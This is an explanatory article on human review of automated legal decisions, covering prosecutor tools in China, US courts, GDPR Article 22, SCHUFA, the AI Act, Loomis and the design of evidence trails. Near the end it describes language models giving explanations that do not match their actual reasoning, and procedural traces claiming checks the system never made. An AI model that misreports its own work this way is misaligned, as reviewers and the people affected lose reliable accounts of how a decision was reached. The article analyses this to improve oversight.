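# Human Review of Automated Legal Decisions: Evidence Trails, Contestability and the Reviewing Lawyer

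## What is an automated legal decision, and who reviews it?

An automated legal decision is an outcome in a legal matter that software decides, recommends or drafts. The outcome can be the grant or refusal of a benefit, a criminal charge, release on bail, a fine, or a judgment against a debtor. Lawyers call such an outcome a disposition, and *automated legal disposition* is the more exact term, because a charge or a bail condition can seriously affect a person without deciding the whole case. Courts, prosecutors' offices and public agencies adopt the software largely to cope with the volume of cases. They commonly give a person, the reviewer, the power to confirm the disposition, change it or send it back. The quality of the review depends a good deal on what the reviewer can see.

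### How much the software settles

In some arrangements, software makes the decision and a human handles complaints. Suppose a benefits agency's program compares a claimant's income with a legal limit and automatically sends a refusal letter if the income is too high. An official opens the file only if the claimant objects, so a wrong refusal stands whenever the claimant does not understand the letter or gives up.

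In other offices, software makes a recommendation and a human signs the decision. Public prosecutors in Yuncheng, a city in China's Shanxi province, use risk scores to decide whether to detain a suspect. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes their system, which takes 60 variables about the crime, the suspect's behaviour afterwards and the suspect's physical and mental condition, and sorts them into five risk levels, each with a score. The scores serve as a proxy for "social danger", a condition that Chinese law spells out in five risks but otherwise leaves to judgment. A similar system at Shanghai's high court uses 32 indicators and one in a district of Guangzhou uses 43, so officials applying the same statute work from different lists.

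In some systems, software drafts documents or gathers evidence, and a human decides. In Jiangsu province, a system for prosecutors picks out the points in a file that need review and generates interrogation outlines, case reports, indictments and sentencing recommendations. Guo and Yang class it as an assistant. They contrast it with a system in Guizhou province that models the elements of each crime and may steer how prosecutors see the facts.

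That contrast is less firm than it looks, because a drafted indictment already names a charge. A prosecutor who only tidies the wording is in effect approving a recommendation, whatever the office calls the software. It makes more sense to classify a system by what the person does with its output. Checking a draft also leaves less time for other cases, and the Jiangsu system tracks how many cases each prosecutor handles and how well. Its results can count towards promotion.

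### Reviewers and challengers

The reviewer depends on the type of decision. A judge signs orders and judgments. A prosecutor decides whether to charge. A caseworker at an agency rules on a claim for a benefit or a permit. A court research attorney, a lawyer on the court's staff, checks filings before a judge acts on them. In Los Angeles, research attorneys check requests for default judgment, in which a creditor asks to win because the debtor never answered the lawsuit. The court is considering passing these debt collection requests to clerks, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which tests a software assistant for the task.

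Unlike the reviewing lawyer, the lawyer who challenges a disposition for the affected person owes loyalty to one client and cannot change the outcome, only persuade someone who can. The two may also not see the same material at the same time. Defence lawyers in Colorado told CPR News that they often get digital evidence last, after police and prosecutors (*Way too much body camera footage*, 2026). Everyone has more to review, since a mid-level felony that produced three or four recordings a decade ago now produces 50 to 60. But James Karbach of the state public defender's office said that what others might prepare in two hours can take his office 40.

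Contestability is the affected person's practical ability to have a decision re-examined and changed. A person with a formal right of appeal still lacks this ability if their lawyer cannot finish reviewing the evidence before the hearing.

### What the reviewer has to weigh

A disposition is lawful only if certain conditions, called requirements, are met. The burden of proof determines which side loses if a requirement isn't proven, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the proof must be. American courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil claims succeed if the facts are more likely true than not. To hold someone after an arrest, a court needs probable cause, roughly a reasonable ground to believe that the person committed the offence. The same file can meet one of these standards and fail another, so a reviewer learns little from a program's conclusion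 that the evidence is "sufficient" without knowing which standard it applied.

Incriminating material in the file supports guilt or liability, while exculpatory material counts against it or weakens the evidence for it.

Police in Gilbert, Arizona, use Draft One, an Axon product that turns body-camera audio into a draft report, which the officer must then check. As ABC15 reports in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, one such report, with a felony allegation of aggravated assault, reached Daniel Fenzel, a county court commissioner. He found no probable cause for the allegation because the narrative gave too little to show that the alleged victim reasonably feared imminent injury, which was one of the requirements. The narrative also recorded that the suspect had made no specific threats and had not moved towards the alleged victim. A reader checking the report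 against each requirement could therefore find exculpatory material in the same document that supported the arrest.

Fenzel found probable cause for the lesser charges, but he gave the evidence limited weight because the court knew little about how much of the narrative the software had written. In a drink-driving case, he went further and released the suspect. The trooper's report carried a notice that its facts came solely from the officer's account, but the papers did not include that original account.

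In both cases the commissioner lacked an evidence trail, which is a record that links each finding to the source passages for and against it, the rule applied and the version of the system used. A procedural trace is much weaker. It lists the steps the system reports taking, such as searching the file, comparing the dates and checking the statute. The list can be complete and tidy even when the finding is wrong.

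### Four results of a review

Once a disposition reaches a reviewer, there are four possible results. "Rejects" here includes changing the disposition and sending it back.

| | The disposition is right | The disposition is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer upholds it** | Correct confirmation | False confirmation |
| **The reviewer rejects it** | False reversal | Correct reversal |

False confirmation gets most of the attention. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. Over-reliance is a narrower term for accepting a wrong recommendation on a question the reviewer would have answered correctly alone. To measure it, an experimenter therefore needs to know how reviewers answer without the machine. Researchers have studied how judges respond to machine advice, including in an experiment in Pakistan.

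False reversal deserves as much care, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *a* be the share of dispositions that are right before review, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects by mistake. If every rejection turns a wrong outcome into a right one or the reverse, the share that is right after review is

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

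and review improves the total only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *ar*.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the software's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct decisions. If the software decides 900 of 1,000 files correctly, review raises the total to 915. If it decides 970 correctly, review lowers the total to about 940, because the reviewer catches 18 errors but overturns about 48 correct decisions.

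Reviewing accurate software can still be worthwhile, because the sum treats both errors as equally bad and they seldom are. Wrongly charging someone usually does more harm than making an office read a sound file twice, which often takes only time. However, a single accuracy figure for "human plus machine" can hide a reviewer who catches nothing or one who rejects far too much. The table also omits wrong dispositions that nobody contests, which never reach a reviewer when software decides and humans hear only complaints.

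### Where such systems stand in 2026

American federal judges who use AI mostly use it for preparatory work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738, with each type of court represented in proportion, and received 112 replies in December 2025. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%).

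Very few judges reported anything close to an automated disposition. According to the legal news site LawNext, 1.8% said they use AI to "make decisions" and 4.5% to "inform decisions", or about two and five judges respectively. Another 1.8% use it to draft orders, opinions or other documents for filing. Fewer than a quarter of the judges approached responded, and they were reporting their own behavior on a sensitive subject. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked about tasks, 50.9% said they do not use AI in their work, although only 38.4% had said they never use any of the listed tools. The overall margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points.

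Some judges were unsure what their staff do with AI, and a judge who doesn't know that software helped write a memo can't review its contribution. Jaitley and colleagues report that 24.1% of the judges had no official policy on AI, or 41.7% counting those who discourage AI without forbidding it. One judge described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the 11 cases the memo cited were fake.

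Prosecutors in Salt Lake County, Utah, use software to gather evidence but make the charging decisions themselves, according to District Attorney Sim Gill in KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence* (October 2026). In his example, five officers wearing cameras on a 45-minute call record nearly four hours of video. The software makes searchable transcripts and flags moments that may matter, which an attorney then watches. The office also uses AI for legal research on closed systems, and its attorneys must read the sources themselves. Gill said the office does not use AI to write motions or make substantive legal decisions.

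This is the district attorney's own account, and it includes no figures on how often the software misses something. The risk is in the footage nobody watches. An attorney can check a flagged passage in minutes, but to find an unflagged passage that helps the suspect, someone has to go through the rest of the recording, which is the work the software was meant to save.

Unaided human judgment is not a fixed standard here either. KSL's *Audit calls for more transparency* reports that state auditors found the same office lacked adequate written policies for screening cases. Management told the auditors that it preferred to go case by case, and they concluded that similar cases had ended differently as a result. It is hard to call any one confirmation or reversal in such an office wrong, because the office has not written down what a correct decision would be.

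The boldest claim comes from Shanghai, where developers led by Shi Yong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote that their AI system could replace prosecutors in decision-making "to a certain extent". *Chinese scientists develop AI ‘prosecutor’ that can press its own charges* (Chen, South China Morning Post, December 2021) reports that the Pudong district prosecutors' office built and tested the system. *'More than 97% accuracy'* (Korea Times, 2021) describes how it works. The program takes a written case description that a human has prepared and extracts 1,000 "traits", most of them too small or abstract to make sense to a person. It uses these to choose a charge from Shanghai's eight most common crimes, including theft, fraud, dangerous driving and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". An older tool called System 206 then assesses the evidence.

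The 97% is the developers' own figure, from a paper in the Chinese journal *Management Review*, and press accounts disagree on what it measures. The Korea Times reports that the machine files the right charge and was trained on more than 17,000 cases. *AI Prosecutor Gets Better at Handling Crime* (Science and Technology Daily, 2022) reports that it judges guilt and was tested on the 17,000 cases. Accuracy on cases used in training would be weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. If the program's answers were checked against the charges prosecutors had originally filed, the 97% measures agreement with those prosecutors, including their mistakes. Neither article explains the scoring. Until someone describes the test or repeats it independently, the figure can't show how safely a prosecutor could sign what the system produces. An unnamed prosecutor in Guangzhou asked whether the prosecutor, the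 machine or its designer would answer for the remaining errors.

Shanghai's prosecutors set out their requirements for a 2026 upgrade in a newer procurement specification, *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求*, with a deadline of 31 July 2027. It covers 12 offences, five of which were also on the 2021 list, but does not mention the 2021 system. It describes what the prosecutors are ordering, so there are no results yet. The software is to read the whole case file, flag contradictions in the evidence and draft a review report that runs from the basic facts to a recommended opinion. It must reach at least 90% accuracy in its answers and produce at least 1,000 documents a month. The prosecutor can edit each passage and must confirm it before it counts as reviewed. Each summary of evidence is to link back to the exact words in the file, which would provide much of an evidence trail. But once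 a prosecutor edits the software's text, the link stops working unless the prosecutor has the software analyse the material again.

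## What does the law demand of human review?

In the Shanghai specification, a passage of the software's report counts as reviewed once a prosecutor confirms it. Under European and British law, it also matters whether the human had any real influence on the outcome. If not, the affected person gains additional rights. American law leaves much more to individual courts and agencies.

### The European ban on decisions without a human

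The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), reads this as a ban, and held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that an organisation can infringe Article 22 even if the person never invokes it.

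There are three exceptions. An organisation may take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards. Public agencies will usually need such a law, since a benefit claim isn't a contract and people can rarely consent freely to an authority that controls their income. The CJEU held that the authorising law must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. The law must also require the organisation to use appropriate statistical methods and keep the risk of errors low.

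Human review therefore matters at two stages. The ban does not apply if there is real human involvement before the decision. After a lawful automated decision, the person affected can ask for a human to review it. A benefits agency that sends automatic refusals and reads only the objections relies on this later review, so it needs a law that permits the automatic refusals.

The GDPR doesn't cover police and prosecutors when they handle data to investigate or prosecute crimes. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 does, and its Article 11 contains a similar ban on solely automated decisions, except where a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. However, the directive's right of access doesn't include the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under data protection law, a person refused a phone contract can therefore demand a fuller explanation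 of the software than a person facing a criminal charge. The accused must rely instead on criminal procedure, including the prosecutor's duty to disclose exculpatory material.

### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA, made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having software calculate a score and a person sign the refusal.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives banks scores predicting whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

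The CJEU checked the three conditions of Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore played a determining role, and calculating it was already a decision under Article 22. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the result depended on a finding of fact about how banks behave.

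The court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrives at a score.

The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose caseworkers refuse nearly everyone the software marks as ineligible. But the court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret. If the software is right in 97% of files, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will agree with it 97% of the time, while one who signs everything unread will agree in every file. Their agreement rates are almost the same, and their decisions differ only in the 3% of files where the software was wrong.

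### Review that was only symbolic

In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at what human reviewers actually did when it ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It argued that a specialist risk team examined such signals and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated anyone. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

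The appeal court considered the involvement of Uber's employees little more than symbolic. Uber had failed to show what the employees knew or were qualified to judge, and the employees had not spoken to the drivers. In the litigation against Ola, the Dutch courts also treated automatic deductions from drivers' earnings as decisions without human involvement.

So two signatures don't guarantee that a review was real. Uber had to prove that its review was, and having a written procedure wasn't enough. An office in the same position would need records of what its reviewers read, whether they heard the other side and how often they changed the outcome.

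Europe's data protection authorities had set out a similar test in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. Someone who sees only the software's summary would struggle to do that, because the summary may omit a passage that counts against the result. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they come closer than the GDPR itself to specifying what a reviewer needs to see.

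### The explanation owed to the person

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision under Article 22 to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because the agency had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), the contract would have cost her €10 a month.

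The CJEU held that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used. The judgment, as datenschutz notizen quotes it, also requires the explanation to be concise, transparent and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every processing step meets that standard.

The court suggested that an organisation could explain how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose an agency's program counts €300 of monthly income that a claimant no longer receives. She knows what to dispute if the agency tells her that she would have qualified without that income, but not if it tells her only that the program "considered income, savings and household size".

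An organisation that believes explaining an automated decision would reveal a trade secret must take the matter to the data protection authority or a court rather than simply refuse. The authority or court then weighs the interests on each side, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. It can examine the material in private. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret.

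Under this ruling, OQ would have got a fuller explanation than SCHUFA gave her. The ruling still doesn't require an evidence trail, since the organisation doesn't have to cite the passage in the file that supports each finding or point out contrary material. The duty to explain clearly covers decisions made without human involvement, so an office that reviews files properly may, awkwardly, owe the person less explanation of its software than an office that doesn't review them at all.

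### Has Article 22 changed?

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules, but no change has become law. The proposal would have replaced the "right not to be subject" to an automated decision with a list of cases in which organisations may take one. It would also have let organisations treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even where a human could have made it.

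Member state governments seem to have backed away from this. In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the change to Article 22 appeared to be gone from the governments' first compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions changes on research, sensitive data and excessive requests, but none to Article 22.

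As of 24 November 2026, the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, which it must do before negotiations can begin, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The Parliament could still revive the Commission's version.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates the software and how offices use it. The strictest rules for legal work apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes software that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. It also includes tools that police and prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, profile people during an investigation, or assess the risk that someone will offend. Software that helps a public authority decide who gets essential benefits is on the list too.

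A tool that drafts indictments is harder to classify. The Act counts prosecuting authorities as law enforcement, so the entry about courts may not cover them, and the law enforcement entries don't mention drafting. The classification would depend largely on whether the tool evaluates the evidence, and it is hard to see how it could produce a useful draft without doing so.

Article 6(3) takes some listed systems out of the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk of harm. They must fit one of four descriptions:

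- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Otherwise, the company that supplies the software decides for itself whether an exception applies.

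The preamble to the Act gives indexing, searching and speech processing as examples of preparatory work. If a prosecutor in the EU used software like Salt Lake County's, the supplier could plausibly claim this exception, even though the software's flags largely determine which footage the attorney watches. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) raise a related objection to the exception for tools that detect patterns. They argue that people can rely too much even on software meant only to support a human decision, and that the exceptions set no standard for the human who is supposed to prevent this.

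For systems that remain high-risk, Article 12 requires automatic logs of events. The Act specifies what a log must contain at minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A court's system could therefore comply by logging when it ran and whether it malfunctioned, without recording which page of the file supported which finding. Article 26 requires the office using the system to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, but many appeals take longer.

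Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that a human can oversee it effectively. The reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. Under Article 26, the office must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them, although special rules apply to this notice in law enforcement.

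Article 86 entitles an affected person to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that a human made on the basis of the system's output, so it helps people who get no explanation under the GDPR because the human review was real. It is only a right to an explanation, so a person who wants the decision changed has to use the GDPR, where it applies, or an ordinary appeal.

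These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The AI part of the Omnibus package, which the EU adopted on 29 June 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on certain conditions, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported in April that the Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027 either. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply.

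### The trouble with "awareness"

Article 14 requires the supplier to enable the reviewer "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU rule to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and they doubt that anyone can easily enforce it.

The Act expressly puts this duty on the supplier, although many causes of the bias come from the office. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, but not a caseworker's workload, fatigue or what happens to them if they disagree with the machine too often. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an office shares the duty as far as it controls these causes, because Article 26 requires it to provide competence and support. This reading is sensible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, so a court could disagree.

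It is also unclear what a supplier has to do. It might just display a line such as "Remember that this system can make mistakes". Laux and Ruschemeier consider this too little, since Article 14 requires *effective* oversight and a supplier can't know whether a warning achieves that without checking. They would like technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, or to include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

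A regulator that wants to fine a supplier for breaching the duty would probably try to show that automation bias occurred, because awareness is a state of mind. One wrong confirmation proves very little, since the reviewer may have read the whole file and made an honest mistake. Psychologists normally establish a bias through experiments with many decisions, but recreating an office's working conditions would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only practical route for now. An expert might look at the warnings reviewers received or the time stamps of their decisions. If a caseworker approved 40 refusals in 20 minutes, the logs would be strong evidence even without an experiment.

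They see a deeper problem in legal cases. To call a decision biased, you need to know the right answer, and in law only another legal procedure can supply it. This is true of contested judgments, such as whether a threat made someone fear imminent injury, but less true of many of the errors a reviewer should catch. Anyone can usually check in the file whether a creditor delivered the lawsuit to the right address, or whether a program added up someone's income correctly. An office could therefore collect decent evidence of automation bias on these simpler requirements, even if the harder ones stay open to argument.

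The Act also doesn't mention the opposite bias, where reviewers reject too many of a system's outputs. A supplier worried about Article 14 could design its system in a way that encourages this, and the false reversals would harm both the office and the people who had received correct decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted that risk to keep decisions in human hands. That choice is easier to defend for criminal charges than when a wary official refuses a benefit that the software rightly granted.

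An office that satisfies the AI Act can still break the GDPR. In SCHUFA, the CJEU looked at how strongly the final decision depended on the score. If a well-trained caseworker understands automation bias but follows the score almost every time, the decision may still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires the organisation to consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

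Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. For ordinary personal data, the organisation can take significant automated decisions on most lawful grounds, subject to safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, and these limits will matter in many disability claims.

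Police and prosecutors have separate rules with similar safeguards. They can withhold these safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. This protects people who can't object because they don't know about the decision, but nobody outside the office might see how well it was reconsidered.

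The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, gave a fuller account of real review in its 2023 guidance on AI and data protection, under the old Article 22. It said reviewers should be active and able to go against the system's recommendation. They should weigh and interpret the recommendation, and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This is a sensible way to handle the ambiguity of high agreement rates, because an office whose software is usually right can agree with it most of the time, provided it can show that its reviewers genuinely assessed the output.

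### Courts and agencies in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. The best-known court ruling is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

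Loomis argued that he couldn't test the accuracy of the scores because the company kept its method secret. The court rejected this, reasoning that he had the report itself and could check the answers and public records on which the program had relied. Those checks can help a defendant correct a wrong date of birth or a conviction that belongs to somebody else, but they don't let him argue that the program gives too much weight to, for example, his age at first arrest. On this point, someone in the position of the Austrian phone customer is better off, because she can at least ask an authority or a court to examine a claim of secrecy.

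The court did limit how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live under supervision in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies had raised questions about how the program classifies minority offenders. Researchers have since tested warnings of this kind in an experiment.

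The requirement for independent reasons is the strongest part of the ruling, because an appeal court can compare the reasons with the file. But a judge who has already seen "high risk" can usually find something in a criminal record to justify a longer sentence, and may sincerely believe the score made no difference. In Loomis's case, the judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted that.

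Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines "high-impact" AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't escape the rules by having a person sign off on it, as it might under a test that covers only "solely" automated decisions.

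Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who operate them. They must also provide suitable human oversight and give affected people timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. The memorandum dropped a 2024 requirement to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The right to review is less useful without notice, because someone who doesn't know about the software may not think to ask whether it made a mistake.

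M-25-21 binds federal agencies but not courts or state prosecutors, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the memo's minimum practices. A person asking a judge to overturn a federal decision must generally rely on constitutional due process or administrative law. Lawyers who sign court papers are professionally responsible for them, even if software wrote the draft.

The table sets out the main differences. For the AI Act, it describes the duties due from December 2027.

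| Regime | Reviewer's authority | Information owed to the affected person | Right to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Real influence and the power to change the outcome; otherwise the decision counts as automated | For automated decisions, the procedure and principles actually applied and the personal data used | For lawful automated decisions, human intervention, a chance to give a view and a challenge |
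| EU Law Enforcement Directive | A human must take part unless a law authorises an automated decision | Access to personal data, but no express right to the logic involved | At least human intervention where a law authorises an automated decision |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in Annex III | Power to disregard or reverse the output, with training and support | Notice of the system's use, with special rules for law enforcement, and an explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision | A complaint to the regulator, but no right to a new decision |
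| UK data protection law | "Meaningful" involvement; otherwise safeguards apply | Information about significant automated decisions | Representations, human intervention and a challenge, with exceptions for law enforcement |
| Wisconsin sentencing under *Loomis* | The judge decides and must give reasons independent of the score | The report with its scores and warnings, but not the program's weights | Disputing the data at sentencing, then an ordinary appeal |
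| US federal agencies under M-25-21 | Trained operators and oversight suited to the use | No general duty to notify the person of AI's role | Timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal |

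## What must an evidence trail contain?

A log can satisfy the EU's AI Act without linking any finding to a page in the file, but a reviewer can't do much without those links. The other contents of an evidence trail depend on what the reviewer has to check, and an invented debt case illustrates most of them.

### A debt claim with two dates

Suppose a company that buys old debts sues a man over a credit card on 10 January 2025. He doesn't respond, so the company asks for a default judgment. The company had four years from his last payment to sue. In the complaint, the document that starts the lawsuit, it alleges that he last paid on 4 December 2021. But one of the exhibits, an account statement from January 2022, gives the date as 4 December 2020.

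If the complaint is right, the company had until 4 December 2025 to sue and did so on time. If the statement is right, the deadline was 4 December 2024 and the claim is 37 days late. Someone at the company may have typed the wrong year.

Software that cites only the complaint will report that the claim is in time. The reviewer opens the citation, finds the date 4 December 2021, calculates the four-year period and signs. The confirmation is false even though every quotation in the trail is accurate. If the trail also cites the statement, the reviewer sees two dates a year apart and can refuse the judgment unless the company proves the later payment.

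Splitting the requirement into parts would also help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* explains that in California, the complaint must allege the date of last payment, and evidence in a sworn declaration must support that date. The company must also have sued within four years of a supported date. The complaint proves only that the company alleged the date. A trail that lists these conditions separately would show a blank next to the sworn evidence if the software did not find any.

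### The entries

A trail for the debt claim could look like this. "For" and "against" refer to whether the company met the requirement.

| Entry | What the reviewer can check with it | In the debt case |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Whether the software asked the right legal question | The company sued within four years of a last payment that sworn evidence supports |
| Finding | What the software concluded | Not met |
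| Passages for | Whether the file supports the requirement | Complaint, page 2: last payment on 4 December 2021 |
| Passages against | Whether the file contradicts it | Account statement, page 31: last payment on 4 December 2020 |
| Searched and not found | Whether the software looked in the right places | No record of a payment in 2021 in any exhibit; page 40 illegible |
| Rule and its version | Whether the software applied the law in force at the time | Four-year limit, as in force on 10 January 2025 |
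| System version | Whether a known fault could affect the finding | The model, its instructions and its search settings on the day it ran |
| Later human changes | Who is responsible for the present wording | Attorney confirmed the finding on 3 March and corrected one page number |

Each passage needs an exact location and information about its source document. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which describes software for reviewing money-laundering alerts, gives every piece of evidence a permanent identifier, a source type and the time from which it applies. In the debt case, the source type would have shown the reviewer that the 2021 date came from an allegation. The software also records who may see each item, and a legal office would need the same record for sealed or privileged documents.

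The entry for failed searches is easy to leave out because there is no passage to quote. "No evidence of a later payment" could mean that the software read the whole file or only a few pages. The assistant tested for the Los Angeles court looks at 4 or 10 pages, depending on the requirement, and the files average about 55 pages. Its developers rarely saw it miss a relevant page in the cases they used to build it. Still, a reviewer who knows which pages it read can check the rest, at least when the sum is large or the finding seems odd.

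The trail must also record which version of the rules the program applied, because rules change. If a benefits agency raises its income limit in April, a program that applies the new limit to a claim from March can quote every payslip correctly and still reach the wrong result. The trail needs the version of the system too, not just the name of the product. This matters mostly after someone discovers a mistake, when the office has to find the other files that the same version handled.

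California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires police who use AI to write a report to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. The law defines the first draft as the initial text that the software produced alone. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, police must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage went into the report. EFF, an American digital rights group that supported the law, points out that judges and defence lawyers can then see which parts the officer wrote and which the software wrote.

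An earlier version of the bill in the California Legislature (2025) went further, requiring the program to keep every change and identify who made it. The Assembly later narrowed the audit trail, according to the Legislature's floor analysis. Comparing the first draft with the final report still shows that, say, "he stepped back" became "he stepped forward". But if a supervisor also worked on the text, the comparison can't show who made that change.

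### Three things called an explanation

Software that explains its findings may give the reviewer evidence from the file, an account of which inputs influenced the model, or a procedural trace. These serve different purposes, and only evidence from the file lets the reviewer test whether a finding is right.

In the debt case, the evidence is the sentence in the complaint and the line in the statement. Both documents exist independently of the software, so the reviewer can check the finding against them and disagree with it.

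An account of what influenced a finding describes the model. LIME, a well-known method, estimates which parts of an input most affected the output. It might correctly show that the date in the complaint had by far the largest effect on the finding, but the reviewer could not learn from this when the man last paid.

Eric Loomis would also have needed such an account to argue that COMPAS gave too much weight to a factor such as his age. A company would need one to explain, as the CJEU suggested, how different data would have changed the result.

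Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary prose. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* cites research showing that these explanations don't necessarily match the reasoning that produced the answer. The assistant described in the paper therefore centers its explanations on passages that the reviewer can check.

A procedural trace might read: "Reviewed the complaint, checked all payment dates against the exhibits, confirmed compliance with the limitation period." Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this kind of text "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence". A system can produce such text whether or not it checked anything.

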